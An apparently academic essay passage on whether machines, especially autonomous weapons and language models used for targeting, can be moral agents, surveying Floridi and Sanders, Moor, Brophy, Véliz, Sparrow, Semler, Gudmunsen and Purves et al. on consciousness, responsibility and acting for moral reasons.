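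Retraining the language model on the officers' decisions would not change the engineer's verdict, because a training algorithm is itself a fixed procedure for updating stored numbers, like the procedure for Menace's beads. The same reasoning casts doubt on human agency, because a soldier learning to recognise an ambush might also appear to follow fixed rules at a level that showed every synapse and the chemistry that changes it. Floridi and Sanders therefore require a level at which human beings qualify as agents. This excludes the most detailed levels but leaves many others.

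*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* objects that there are no natural levels, and that the one Floridi and Sanders use for morality is too simple. Floridi denies that the choice is arbitrary, because some levels are more informative or explain more than others. He also thinks a level that hides the code is appropriate for software whose users cannot inspect it. Oddly, the munition would then stop being an agent for an army that obtained the source code. Investigators of a wrongful strike would want that code, because it would best explain what happened. The operator's level is therefore a poor basis for deciding who was at fault, though it may be good enough for predicting what a weapon will do.

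*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between humans and computers. It examines whether an agent that changes its own program could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. Responsibility for the munition is easy to assign, because somebody chose to make it ignore warm objects after ten rocks. Responsibility is harder to assign when designers cannot foresee what a system will learn.

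### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to blame today's software, so they distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for any good or evil of which it is the source. It is responsible only if it also has the intentional states that make praise or blame appropriate. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid both, so he was accountable without being responsible. Likewise, a search-and-rescue dog is accountable for saving lives, though to the dog the search is a game. Parents also correct small children before they hold them responsible.

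People could "censure" a harmful program by modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it without a backup. Floridi compares such re-engineering to building higher banks after a river floods, which does not punish the river. But nobody thinks the river is a moral agent, so being correctable does not help to show that something is one. "Accountable" also usually means having to answer for one's conduct, which neither a dog nor a munition can do.

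A common objection is that the criteria are too weak. A computer worm that learns which disguises get past virus scanners and then wipes a hospital's records would count as a moral agent, because it interacts, acts unprompted, adapts and does harm. So would an adaptive spam filter that loses an important letter. Floridi and Sanders accept such results. They claim only that the worm is the source of an evil and that people should deal with it directly, not that it feels malice or deserves punishment. This view can be useful when large teams have written a program from other people's components and nobody can trace the fault to an individual.

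The reply is consistent, but it makes "moral agent" mean little more than "adaptive source of benefit or harm". Brey (2014) instead calls the components of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", which he thinks captures the role of artefacts without attributing moral agency to them. The adaptability criterion also excludes the wrong things. A drone with unchanging software would fail it even if it always spared the wounded, while the worm would pass. If Lundgren and Wood are right that no state could lawfully field a weapon that rewrites its own rules, lawful weapons are less likely than unlawful ones to meet the criterion.

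### Grades and dimensions of moral agency

Other writers add requirements that bring machines closer to human moral agents. James Moor distinguishes four grades, which Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, explain with examples:

1. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose effects matter morally, such as a kettle that can burn someone's hand.
2. An implicit ethical agent behaves ethically because of how people designed it, but does not represent ethical considerations. A cash machine that dispenses the correct amount is one.
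3. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to decide what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and the legal moves.
4. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

In Moor's grades, a pressure mine is only an ethical impact agent. A munition that cannot fire at buildings marked as hospitals on its map is an implicit ethical agent. One that estimated civilian deaths and weighed them against the military advantage would be an explicit ethical agent even if it weighed them badly, because the grades describe how a machine reaches its decisions. Assigning a grade therefore usually requires looking inside the machine, at details that Floridi and Sanders' preferred level of abstraction leaves out. That is difficult with neural networks. Formosa and Ryan say that a network trained on ethical data is potentially an explicit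 ethical agent, but engineers may be unable to find anything in it that corresponds to a principle.

In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use two scales, one for autonomy and one for sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A machine that is low on both, such as a gun with a childproof safety catch, has only "operational morality", because its designers and users have made all the moral decisions. Full moral agents are high on both, and "functional morality" covers the large area between. An aircraft's autopilot has considerable autonomy but little ethical sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas has some sensitivity but hardly any autonomy. The loitering munition resembles the autopilot. The language model might resemble the adviser, if it took account of who else was in a building it nominated as a target. Using separate scales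 makes it easier to notice when a weapon's autonomy has increased but its sensitivity has not.

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher who works on machine ethics, holds that an agent must originate its own behaviour and act for reasons. Her account of self-origination is similar to Floridi and Sanders's account of agency. Acting for reasons requires states that function as beliefs and as pro-attitudes, such as desires or values, and that together produce the behaviour. For moral agency, some of these reasons must be moral. The worm would not meet this condition, but a drone might if it held its fire because it represented a man as wounded and gave weight to sparing the wounded. Misselhorn distinguishes this functional moral agency from the full human kind, and she opposes letting artificial systems decide over human life and death, even if they are functional moral agents.

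### Ten criteria for language models

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that older criteria for artificial moral agents assumed engineers could read a program's rules, which they cannot do with language models, and he proposes ten replacements. He assumes that these systems only simulate moral agency. His criteria mainly concern competence, because he wants to assess whether a system reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do.

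| Criterion | What the system should do | How Brophy would assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Stay within the range of defensible human judgements | Expert panels and "moral Turing tests" |
| Context sensitivity | Respond to relevant social and cultural details | Human ratings across varied dilemmas |
| Normative integrity | Keep to defined values and resist bias | Data audits and stress tests |
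| Metaethical awareness | Recognise reasonable disagreement and its own limits | Ethically ambiguous questions |
| Systemic resilience | Keep its standards under attack or strain | Adversarial testing |
| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds for relying on it | Scores on other criteria, surveys and observed reliance |
| Corrigibility | Change when people correct it | Speed and effectiveness of the change |
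| Partial transparency | Give usable reasons for its decisions | Clarity, consistency and usefulness of those reasons |
| Functional autonomy | Handle complex tasks without constant oversight | Tasks it completes unaided within ethical limits |
| Moral imagination | Answer new dilemmas well and criticise bad norms | Qualitative judgement of its answers |

Resilience, corrigibility and functional autonomy are the easiest to test, because testers can count successful attacks, lasting corrections and completed tasks. Testers could check context sensitivity by describing two people digging beside a road, mentioning in one version that the hole joins an irrigation channel, and seeing whether the system's answer changes. Moral concordance is testable where people largely agree, but on proportionality, where conscientious commanders differ, a panel could do little more than reject extreme answers.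 Tests of normative integrity and metaethical awareness also depend on someone deciding which values the system should keep to and which disagreements are reasonable.

Trustworthiness has no independent test, and surveys can only measure whether people trust a system, not whether they should. Moral imagination is even harder to test. In Brophy's example, a model trained on texts from the slave-owning American South might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape. A panel that shared the prejudices of those texts would give the model high marks for concordance. The testers would need better moral views than the panel's to see that the model lacked moral imagination. Brophy admits that current tools cannot rigorously guarantee moral competence, and calls his criteria partly aspirational.

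For partial transparency, Brophy accepts "sound confabulation", his term for a well-reasoned justification that need not describe how the system actually reached its decision. As he points out, people often invent reasons after the fact too, which is why investigators check a soldier's account against other evidence. Investigators can use a sound confabulation to show that some good reason for a strike existed, but not to determine whether the same fault will cause another wrongful strike.

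The criteria can also conflict. Suppose the target-nominating model receives an instruction to treat a clinic as a command post. A corrigible system would accept a genuine correction, a resilient one would reject an enemy's attempt to manipulate it, and one with normative integrity would refuse to endanger patients without good evidence. The instruction might be worded identically in each case. Testing each ability separately would not show whether the system could tell which ability the situation called for.

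Brophy expects critics to call all this "moral fakery", like an actor's portrayal of a virtuous man. He accepts the comparison, as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. This reasonably answers the question of competence, but an actor follows a script, and war regularly produces situations that nobody has rehearsed. Brophy also gave ChatGPT-4o a series of scenarios about a driverless bus and found its answers impressive. Those answers are only written responses about a bus with failed brakes, so they don't show how the model would behave if it controlled one.

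### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that nobody had given a good reason to build artificial moral agents, by which they meant robots that reason morally without real-time human input. As Formosa and Ryan recount, they think engineers should build safe machines instead. A lift door that might crush someone needs a sensor, not moral reasoning. A machine also doesn't need to be a moral agent just because it works in a morally sensitive setting. By that standard even toasters would have to be moral agents, since almost any machine can hurt somebody.

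Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but think that safety is not always enough for other machines. A robot that is merely safe will not push anyone into a river, but it will not rescue someone who falls in either. A robot nurse with too little medicine must choose between patients, and one designed only for safety may force medicine on a patient who has the right to refuse it. They also discuss a driverless car that must hit either one person or several, with no time to consult a human. They think simple artificial moral agents of this kind are probably already possible.

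The car is a weaker example than it seems. If engineers decide in advance that it should hit as few people as possible, van Wynsberghe and Robbins can say that the engineers made the moral choice and the car only counts pedestrians. Formosa and Ryan classify such a car as an explicit ethical agent because it itself represents and applies the principle. So they disagree partly about what counts as making a judgement.

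In war, "build safe machines instead" is incomplete advice, because a weapon that could harm nobody would be useless. Proportionality also requires the sort of weighing that Formosa and Ryan think goes beyond safety. Even so, they say that concerns about military robots are reasons either to ban machines designed to kill people or to think very carefully before deploying them, and that people may want to keep a human in the decision. Unlike the car, which must hit someone once its brakes fail, the drone above the two diggers can usually keep watching or wait for an officer. The argument from lack of time is stronger for a system that intercepts incoming missiles, but such a system seldom has to judge whether a person is a farmer.

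Formosa and Ryan also take seriously the worry that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. They reply that this depends on how many decisions people hand over, and that it is not a reason to rule out building such machines altogether. It is a reason for an army to keep its officers practising, because an officer who had approved a machine's nominations for years might no longer notice when one was wrong.

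### Machines in practices of responsibility

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate over artificial moral agency is conceptually confused and has little practical effect, because it remains divided between standard and functionalist conceptions of moral agency. They propose asking how, and to what extent, people should include machines in practices that normally presuppose moral agency and responsibility.

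Armies have many such practices, and the answer may differ between them. After a mistaken strike, an inquiry might question the model that nominated the target, provided that investigators checked its answers against the logs. A commander might suspend it from duty, as she would an officer whose judgement she doubted. It would make less sense to court-martial it or to send it to apologise to the victims' families. An army could make each of these decisions without a general definition of a moral agent.

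The older questions remain, however. An inquiry can use the model's answers only if they are connected in some way to what caused the nomination. Suspending the model makes sense even if it doesn't understand why, because the aim is to prevent further mistakes. But a reprimand is supposed to make an offender recognise a wrong and care about it, so people would still have to ask whether a machine can do either before deciding whether reprimands should extend to machines.

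## Whether a moral agent must be conscious

Many philosophers think that a reprimand could not make a machine care that it had done wrong, because machines feel nothing. On this view, machines lack phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as the pain of a burn. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished this from access consciousness, which a mental state has when its content is available for memory, reasoning and action. A drone's record that a man is wounded could be available to the rest of its software without the drone feeling anything. Philosophers who disagree about whether a moral agent must feel can still agree that it needs access consciousness.

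### Borrowed intentions

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She started from a common account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause behaviour that then helps or harms somebody. A computer's behaviour can harm people, but Johnson held that the intentions behind it belong to the people who design and use the computer. On this view, a drone that fires at a man with a spade is carrying out purposes that engineers and officers gave it. Johnson thought that even if a computer's internal states counted as beliefs and desires, it would not intend anything, because intending comes from an agent's freedom.

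Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, lists Johnson among the sceptics who seem to presuppose consciousness without saying so. But Johnson's argument is about where a machine's purposes come from, which is a separate matter from whether it feels. If engineers built a robot that felt pain, its purposes would still come from them. People also get purposes from others. A recruit may learn from his sergeant to hold his fire when in doubt, and after some years other people regard this restraint as his own. Johnson needs to explain how the recruit made it his own and why a machine could not do the same.

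### Punishment and blame

Kenneth Himma's arguments from 2009 concern consciousness directly. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, recounts two of them. The first has three premises:

1. Moral agents are accountable for what they do.
2. Whoever is accountable is open to praise and blame, and so to reward and punishment.
3. It is "conceptually impossible to reward or punish something that is not conscious".

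If all three are true, every moral agent is conscious. Himma's second argument is that moral agents deliberate, and that the concept of deliberation presupposes conscious reasoning. A functionalist will deny that deliberation requires conscious reasoning.

The third premise is plausible if punishment has to hurt. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, observes that locking a robot in a cell would not really punish it, because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for someone who values freedom. The second premise is weaker, because someone who cannot be punished can still be to blame. A bomber who falls into a permanent coma after his attack, for example, is still to blame for the deaths. Semler accepts that it would be pointless to praise an unfeeling agent in order to please it, but thinks that the agent could still deserve the praise. Himma might correctly reply that the bomber was conscious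 when he acted, but this does not explain why someone has to be able to suffer in order to be at fault.

### Knowing what pain is like

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being, and behaves identically, but has no experiences. Véliz's "moral zombies" give to charity, keep promises and betray their friends just as people do, without pleasure, empathy or guilt. Such creatures seem conceivable. Véliz asks whether they are conceivable as moral agents, and argues that they are not:

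1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a moral reason for someone only if it matters to her because she understands its moral significance.
3. To understand what it means to inflict pain, one must know what pain feels like.
4. A being that feels nothing does not know this, and nothing matters to it.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop treading on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Véliz requires only some experience of pleasure and pain. Someone who has never given birth can still want to relieve a woman in labour. People use their own experience to imagine what an act would do to others, and the thought of injuring someone can make them flinch. For Véliz, feeling therefore provides both an understanding of suffering and the motive to prevent it. She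 concludes that only a conscious being could be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

Véliz also argues that algorithms cannot respond to reasons, and several of her examples have little to do with feeling. She writes that a "killer robot" cannot reflect on the harm it does and become a pacifist, and that nobody can persuade an algorithm to give up the goal its programmers set. But a moral zombie could become a pacifist, because it does whatever a human being would do. If algorithms cannot, the reason must be something other than their lack of feeling. The claim also needs more defence than it did in 2021, because chatbots now refuse some requests and sometimes change their answers when users argue with them. Véliz could reply that their training only makes them behave as if they had been persuaded, but she would then be relying on her premises about understanding and caring rather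 than on how algorithms behave.

She gives two replies to people who think that acting like a moral agent is enough. The first is that programmers can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons. A machine that avoids making people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, will refuse to vaccinate children. This is a serious worry about competence, but it would apply equally to a conscious machine that followed the same rule. The second is that calling algorithms moral agents would let their makers escape blame. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report that most critics agree with her and Johnson that responsibility must always rest with a human being. This concern about blame is a reason to be cautious about calling machines moral agents, but it is not evidence about whether they are.

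### Remorse and the course of a life

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who has written widely on military robots, thinks machines lack the capacity for remorse. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines a man named Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks Adam has been shallow, though he sees nothing wrong with using an app to calculate compound interest. Adam, not the app, will feel remorse if he later comes to think the choice was wrong.

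Sparrow follows Raimond Gaita in holding that a moral dilemma is always a dilemma for a particular person. Nobody else can make Adam's decision about his father, although anyone could do his sums for him. Sparrow argues that a machine cannot face a decision in this way, because it makes no sense to suppose that guilt might ruin its life or that forgiveness might transform it. He also thinks that people could not recognise remorse in a machine, because they see grief in a face rather than inferring it from evidence, and no amount of output from a machine would remove the doubt about what lay behind it. He adds that machines lack moral authority because they have not lived lives that would give their advice weight.

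The story about Adam does not show that the app could never face a decision of its own. He would have been just as shallow had he followed a wise uncle's advice without thinking, so the fault lies in how he used the advice. Sparrow's demand for an expressive face and body is also too strong. A man with complete facial paralysis can feel remorse, and his friends may learn of it from his letters and from how he treats the people he wronged. Sparrow could answer that the man has a human life in which these things make sense. That answer relies on the course of a life, which is the more persuasive part of Sparrow's argument. A system that armies copy, reset and delete at will does not have much of a life that guilt could damage, but this is because of how people treat such systems, which could change.

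### Four capacities without feeling

Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. This is a much higher standard than Floridi and Sanders's. She identifies the capacities most likely to require feeling and argues that none does.

Moral agents act intentionally, which on the usual account requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler points out that many of these states have no particular feel. Someone who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country without any sensation of believing it, and a teacher can want a whiteboard marker without feeling any longing. Some theories identify desire with pleasure at getting what one wants, but Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, the two must be distinct. But the people in her examples are all conscious in other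 ways, and some philosophers hold that an unfelt state is a belief only if its owner could bring it to consciousness. A functionalist will reject this condition, so Semler's first step is most convincing to people who already accept functionalism about belief.

Toddlers can act, but they are not moral agents because they lack concepts such as wrongness. For Semler, having a concept takes more than using a word correctly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary, and someone with moral concepts should be able to distinguish moral rules from mere conventions. Pain is the hardest concept for her view. She replies that people use a third-person concept of pain when they think about somebody else's, and that an agent that feels nothing could still know that people want pain to stop, that it changes how they act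 and that causing it is bad.

Raffaele Rodogno objects that moral concepts depend on emotion as colour concepts depend on sight. A blind woman with a device that identifies light frequencies could make most inferences about colours, but she would not grasp why blue is calming. Semler answers that she still has the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue calms people and how it affects their brains. The comparison does show that an unfeeling agent could find out how bad an injury is only from the reports and behaviour of beings that feel, much as the blind woman must ask sighted people which colours clash. This dependence might make the agent's judgements less reliable, but people also rely on others for much of what they know about morality.

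Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what matters morally, treating it as a reason, and being able to change one's decision accordingly. A man whose quickest way home would injure a bystander might notice the bystander without counting the injury against that route, or he might count it and be unable to stop himself. Semler argues that a person can do all three things without feeling. People can learn about suffering from descriptions, and they often decide correctly when they feel unmoved or when their feelings favour the wrong choice. Véliz thinks that an agent must feel moved by a reason in order to change course. People's dispassionate decisions are evidence against this, although a defender of her view can say that such people would not care about reasons at all if they had never felt anything.

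Someone might follow a moral rulebook perfectly without knowing why its rules are right. Semler uses Alison Hills's account of moral understanding to explain what such a person lacks. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, supply the reasons for a given conclusion, and do the same for similar cases. None of these abilities seems to require feeling. Semler adds that people can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine what an octopus feels.

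Véliz answers the octopus example by saying that people know what their own pain is like and extend that knowledge to other animals. Semler questions how this could work, since a woman who has been sad does not understand severe depression merely by recalling her own sadness. Véliz could reply that even mild pain teaches that a state can be bad in itself for whoever is in it. Semler would ask why an agent could not learn this in another way. Neither can point to a test case, because no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness. Semler admits that her argument is speculative to this extent, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think that feeling is necessary.

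Semler also considers whether an unfeeling agent could be motivated to help others. People often help partly because it feels good, but most philosophers deny that this is the only reason anyone helps. An unfeeling agent could desire that other people be well off, and it might have fewer selfish desires, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. Véliz, who follows Hume, would deny that such an agent cares. Who is right depends on whether caring is only a disposition to protect someone and give weight to his interests, as Semler's argument requires, or also includes being pained by his suffering, which would make Véliz right by definition. Semler concedes that her argument will not persuade people who put emotion at the centre of moral responsibility.

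### Psychopaths

Both sides cite psychopaths as evidence. Véliz describes psychopaths as people of normal or high intelligence who can discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse or sympathy. She thinks this lack of feeling leaves them unable to appreciate morality, which would show that intelligence alone does not produce a moral agent. Elisa Aaltola, whom Semler discusses, distinguishes cognitive empathy, working out what someone else feels, from affective empathy, feeling it too. Psychopaths are said to have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and autistic people the reverse. Since autistic people are moral agents, Aaltola infers that affective empathy is the kind that matters.

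Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who understand morality but behave badly or lack the motivation to behave well. Or they may fail to be moral agents because they have difficulty governing themselves rationally, and not because they lack affective empathy. Comparing psychopaths with other people cannot easily separate these explanations, because the groups differ in more than one respect. Such comparisons also rely on broad generalisations. Jeanette Kennett, who argues that moral agency does not need empathy, describes autistic people as lacking it, whereas Aaltola says they have a great deal of affective empathy.

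A more basic difficulty is that psychopaths are conscious. They feel pain and pleasure, and Véliz considers acquaintance with both sufficient for acting as a competent moral agent. If psychopaths are not moral agents, something besides sentience is necessary. If they are, affective empathy is not necessary, but they may still need the feelings they have. Neither result would show whether a being with no feelings could be a moral agent, though psychopaths do show that a person can talk fluently about morality without being guided by it.

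### Other minds and organisations

Fabio Tollon argues that sentience is an unsafe basis for deciding moral standing, since nobody can observe another being's experiences and people tend to judge by resemblance to themselves. Floridi and Sanders made a similar point about intentions. Gudmunsen extends this reasoning to moral agency, arguing that because humans do not know whether non-humans are conscious, they cannot consider consciousness when deciding whether a non-human is a moral agent. Gudmunsen infers that the concept of moral agency cannot require consciousness of non-humans, and that requiring it only of humans would be arbitrary.

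The restriction to non-humans answers the objection that people have excellent grounds for thinking other humans are conscious. Another objection is that a requirement can be real even if nobody can check whether it is met. Gudmunsen replies with a variation on Putnam's Twin Earth in which half the watery stuff is H₂O, half is XYZ, and nobody could ever find out which is which. The inhabitants' word "water" would surely apply to both. Likewise, whether the term "moral agent" applies cannot depend on a difference that nobody could ever detect.

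This comparison is not close enough, because the inhabitants do not know that there are two liquids, whereas people know what consciousness is from their own case and can wonder whether a machine has it. A requirement can also hold when nobody can tell whether it has been met. Murder, for example, requires an intention to kill or something close to it, even if a court cannot discover what the defendant intended. The argument from other minds is better as practical advice. If an army cannot find out whether a drone is conscious, it should not adopt a rule about drones that depends on the answer.

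Organisations seem to be agents that are not conscious. Suppose that three officers on a targeting board vote on whether a building is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable. The first officer answers yes to both questions, the second only to the question about the objective, and the third only to the question about harm. Each question gets two yes votes, so a board that follows its own findings will approve the strike, although two of the officers think it unlawful. Philip Pettit, one of the two founders of moral functionalism, and Christian List made such cases, in which a group's judgement differs from that of most of its members, central to their theory of group agents. In 2021 List applied a similar approach to artificial intelligence. According to Gudmunsen, List holds that an agent is a moral agent if it can make normative judgements, and that it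 is responsible if it is also well informed and in control of its actions.

The board itself presumably feels nothing, but its members do. Semler notes that a defender of the consciousness requirement can point to this, and Gudmunsen similarly points out that organisations respond to moral reasons through the people in them. So the comparison supports the claim that an agent need not be conscious as a whole, but it does not show that a moral agent can exist with no consciousness anywhere in it.

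### Autonomy without consciousness

Gudmunsen takes a position between the sceptics and those who would count many machines as moral agents. On this view, a moral agent must have intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, respond adequately to moral reasons, and be capable of responsibility, which requires autonomy. It does not need to be conscious. Intentional states are functional states, and many machines already have them. But machines do not normally respond to moral reasons and act autonomously at the same time.

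To explain why, Gudmunsen imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" that applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations. It responds to moral reasons as well as people do, but it is not autonomous because it always defers to the people whose decisions it draws on. A person who formed every moral belief by deferring to others would not be autonomous either. Gudmunsen also argues that an agent is autonomous only if no other agent is the causal source of its actions, and a machine's designer is often that source. This is close to Johnson's complaint about borrowed intentions, but Gudmunsen does not share her conclusion that machines can never be moral agents. Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial organisms evolve, so that no designer chooses what they come to value.

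It is unclear how this test applies to a neural network, whose engineers choose the training data and the goal but not the resulting weights. Engineers who set up an evolving population also choose the conditions under which it evolves. To obtain a moral agent in the way the proposal describes, an army would have to give up much of its control over what its weapons valued, which would give a commander less reason to trust them.

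In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler agrees that present systems are not moral agents but gives a different reason. She argues that language models and systems trained by reinforcement (reward for success) have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. Semler and Gudmunsen both reject the consciousness requirement but disagree about whether existing machines have beliefs.

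### Two judges beside the road

Suppose a conscious officer and a machine that is her exact functional equivalent both watch the two people digging beside the road. By definition, the machine can do anything there that she can. If the dread of killing farmers makes her look again at the trench, some state of the machine makes it look again too. If the sight of a wounded man makes her call off a second strike, the machine calls it off too. But she knows what his pain is like and is distressed by it, and she would feel remorse if she had killed a farmer. Véliz and Sparrow regard such feelings as essential to moral agency. Yet replacing the officer with this machine would not change how many farmers died. The replacement might still matter if a killing must be done for the right reasons, but that is a separate question.

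Real drones match the officer at only some tasks, so a lack of feeling could make them less competent. Alarm at a cry or a limp helps a person quickly notice that something has gone wrong, even in a situation nobody foresaw. Semler accepts that an unfeeling agent might need to be more sensitive in other ways to compensate. Feelings can also mislead. If a bomb on this road killed the officer's friend last week, she may suspect a bomb in every hole. Testers could compare people and machines on unfamiliar scenes to find out whether the machines' substitutes for alarm work as well. Researchers could also investigate whether psychopaths' failures come from missing emotion or from poor self-control, and whether a machine has internal states that function as beliefs.

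People who accepted these results and agreed on every other fact about the machine could still disagree about whether "caring" includes feeling, or whether blame makes sense only for beings that can suffer, because they would be using the words differently. They could give reasons for preferring one use, such as what they want blame to achieve.

There may be no definite answer to whether a machine is conscious, even though this looks like a question of fact. Gudmunsen describes an argument by David Papineau and Peter Carruthers. Whenever people are conscious, they have both a pattern of functional organisation and the brain activity that produces it. The way people use the word "conscious" doesn't determine which of the two it refers to. A silicon equivalent of the officer would have the organisation without the brain activity, so it would be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.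 If that is right and moral agency requires consciousness, there would also be no definite answer to whether the machine was a moral agent.

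## Whether killing in war requires acting for moral reasons

Some philosophers think that a machine would be unfit to kill even if it always decided as a good officer would, because it could not kill for a moral reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) made a well-known case for this view in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, and also argued separately that machines cannot exercise moral judgement at all. They wanted objections to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove and that would not also apply to peaceful machines such as driverless cars.

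### Moral judgement and written rules

The argument about moral judgement depends on codifiability:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete set of rules for it to follow.
2. Nobody can do this, even in principle.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.
4. Whoever decides to kill in war must exercise moral judgement.
5. So people should not leave decisions to kill in war to machines.

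*Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) notes that Purves and his co-authors say little in defence of the first premise and a good deal in defence of the second. They cite McDowell, a critic of moral principles, who thought that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. They also cite philosophers who accept moral principles. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, admitted that hardly any rule of conduct is free of exceptions. Brad Hooker, who thinks the right acts are those that the best set of rules allows, says it can take imagination and sensitivity to tell whether a rule applies. A further rule about how to apply the first one would not help much, because someone would have to judge when that rule applied.

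For proportionality, for example, the defence analyst Paul Scharre has suggested that programmers could limit the number of civilian lives a weapon may risk. Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that no fixed number would work. The acceptable risk depends on how important the objective is, whether there is a less dangerous way to achieve it, and what the political consequences of the deaths would be. With a limit of three, a weapon could risk three lives for a trivial gain but could not risk four to save a city.

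A good decision sometimes breaks the rule. At the Battle of Cape St Vincent in 1797, Horatio Nelson disobeyed Admiral Jervis's orders to achieve what Jervis wanted. When another captain complained, Jervis reportedly said he would forgive that captain too if he ever disobeyed in the same way. Stop Killer Robots (2021), the campaign for a ban, likewise holds that legal and ethical decisions often require people to go beyond a rule to preserve its spirit.

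Purves and his co-authors think moral judgement requires something other than rules, but they do not commit to what it is. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts on cases until they fit together. They think no computer could have any of these. They draw partly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued for decades that explicit instructions cannot reproduce the unspoken know-how of skilled people.

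### Machines that learn from examples

Machine learning casts doubt on the first premise. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that programmers can give a machine a statistical procedure for finding patterns in sample cases, without stating any moral principles. In theory, they could also copy the workings of a human brain in silicon.

Don Howard, whose small neural network illustrated learned moral dispositions, applies the idea to weapons in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (Howard, 2022) and in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed a weapon that explicit legal rules would prevent from firing unlawfully. Critics objected that nobody can write a rule for every contingency. Howard agrees, and would supplement the rules with habits that a network learns from examples.

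Purves and his co-authors would be using "code" in a different sense if they answered that a trained network still only follows code, since every step it takes is arithmetic that somebody could write down. Their argument needs one sense of "codifiable" that makes it plausible both that moral judgement is not codifiable and that a machine could make moral judgements only if it were. Neither sense does this. If "codifiable" means that people can state the principles of moral judgement and apply them mechanically, McDowell and Mill give good reasons to think that moral judgement is not codifiable, but a network that learns does not need it to be. If it means only that some program would give the right verdicts, a machine does need moral judgement to be codifiable, but nothing in McDowell or Mill shows that no such program exists.

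*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) derives a mathematical limit on all programs from Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running. The paper constructs a variation on the trolley problem in which one of two choices is clearly better, but no algorithm can reliably identify it. The result applies to trained networks as well as written rules. However, the situation is highly artificial and unlike that of an officer deciding whether a hole is a ditch. The paper also does not claim that a human would do better.

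Learning systems undermine the claim that machines could never judge well, but they do not show that any machine does. They also make competence harder to check, because engineers mostly have to test a network instead of reading its rules. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent test scenes, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. That result applies only to scenes like those tested, whereas McDowell worried about cases that nobody anticipated.

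Arkin himself objects to neural networks because they cannot justify their decisions and their operators cannot reliably predict what they will do. Howard answers, much as Brophy does, that people also rationalise their decisions after the fact, and adds that people are unpredictable too. This reply is fair but incomplete. Armies have long experience of how soldiers go wrong, and two soldiers rarely go wrong in the same way, whereas a fault in one network would be present in every drone that carried a copy.

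Howard also responds to critics who say that people disagree about which morality to teach. He says there is already a consensus in war, because nearly every state accepts the main principles of the Geneva Conventions. These states agree that excessive civilian harm is prohibited, but they do not agree on how much harm is excessive, which the network would have to learn.

### Soldiers with bad motives or none

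A machine without moral judgement might still do less harm than a person with it. Purves and his co-authors distinguish moral mistakes from empirical ones, such as mistaking a spade for a rifle, and practical ones, such as firing too late. They accept that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the hypothetical example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with none that does so 5 per cent of the time. Anyone who still prefers the soldier needs a reason that does not depend on results.

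Purves and his co-authors offer one:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war ought to act for the right moral reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes, such as a belief and a desire, or the recognition that some fact counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So machines cannot act for any reason, and therefore cannot act for the right ones.
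5. So there is a strong moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill, even if they never choose a wrong target.

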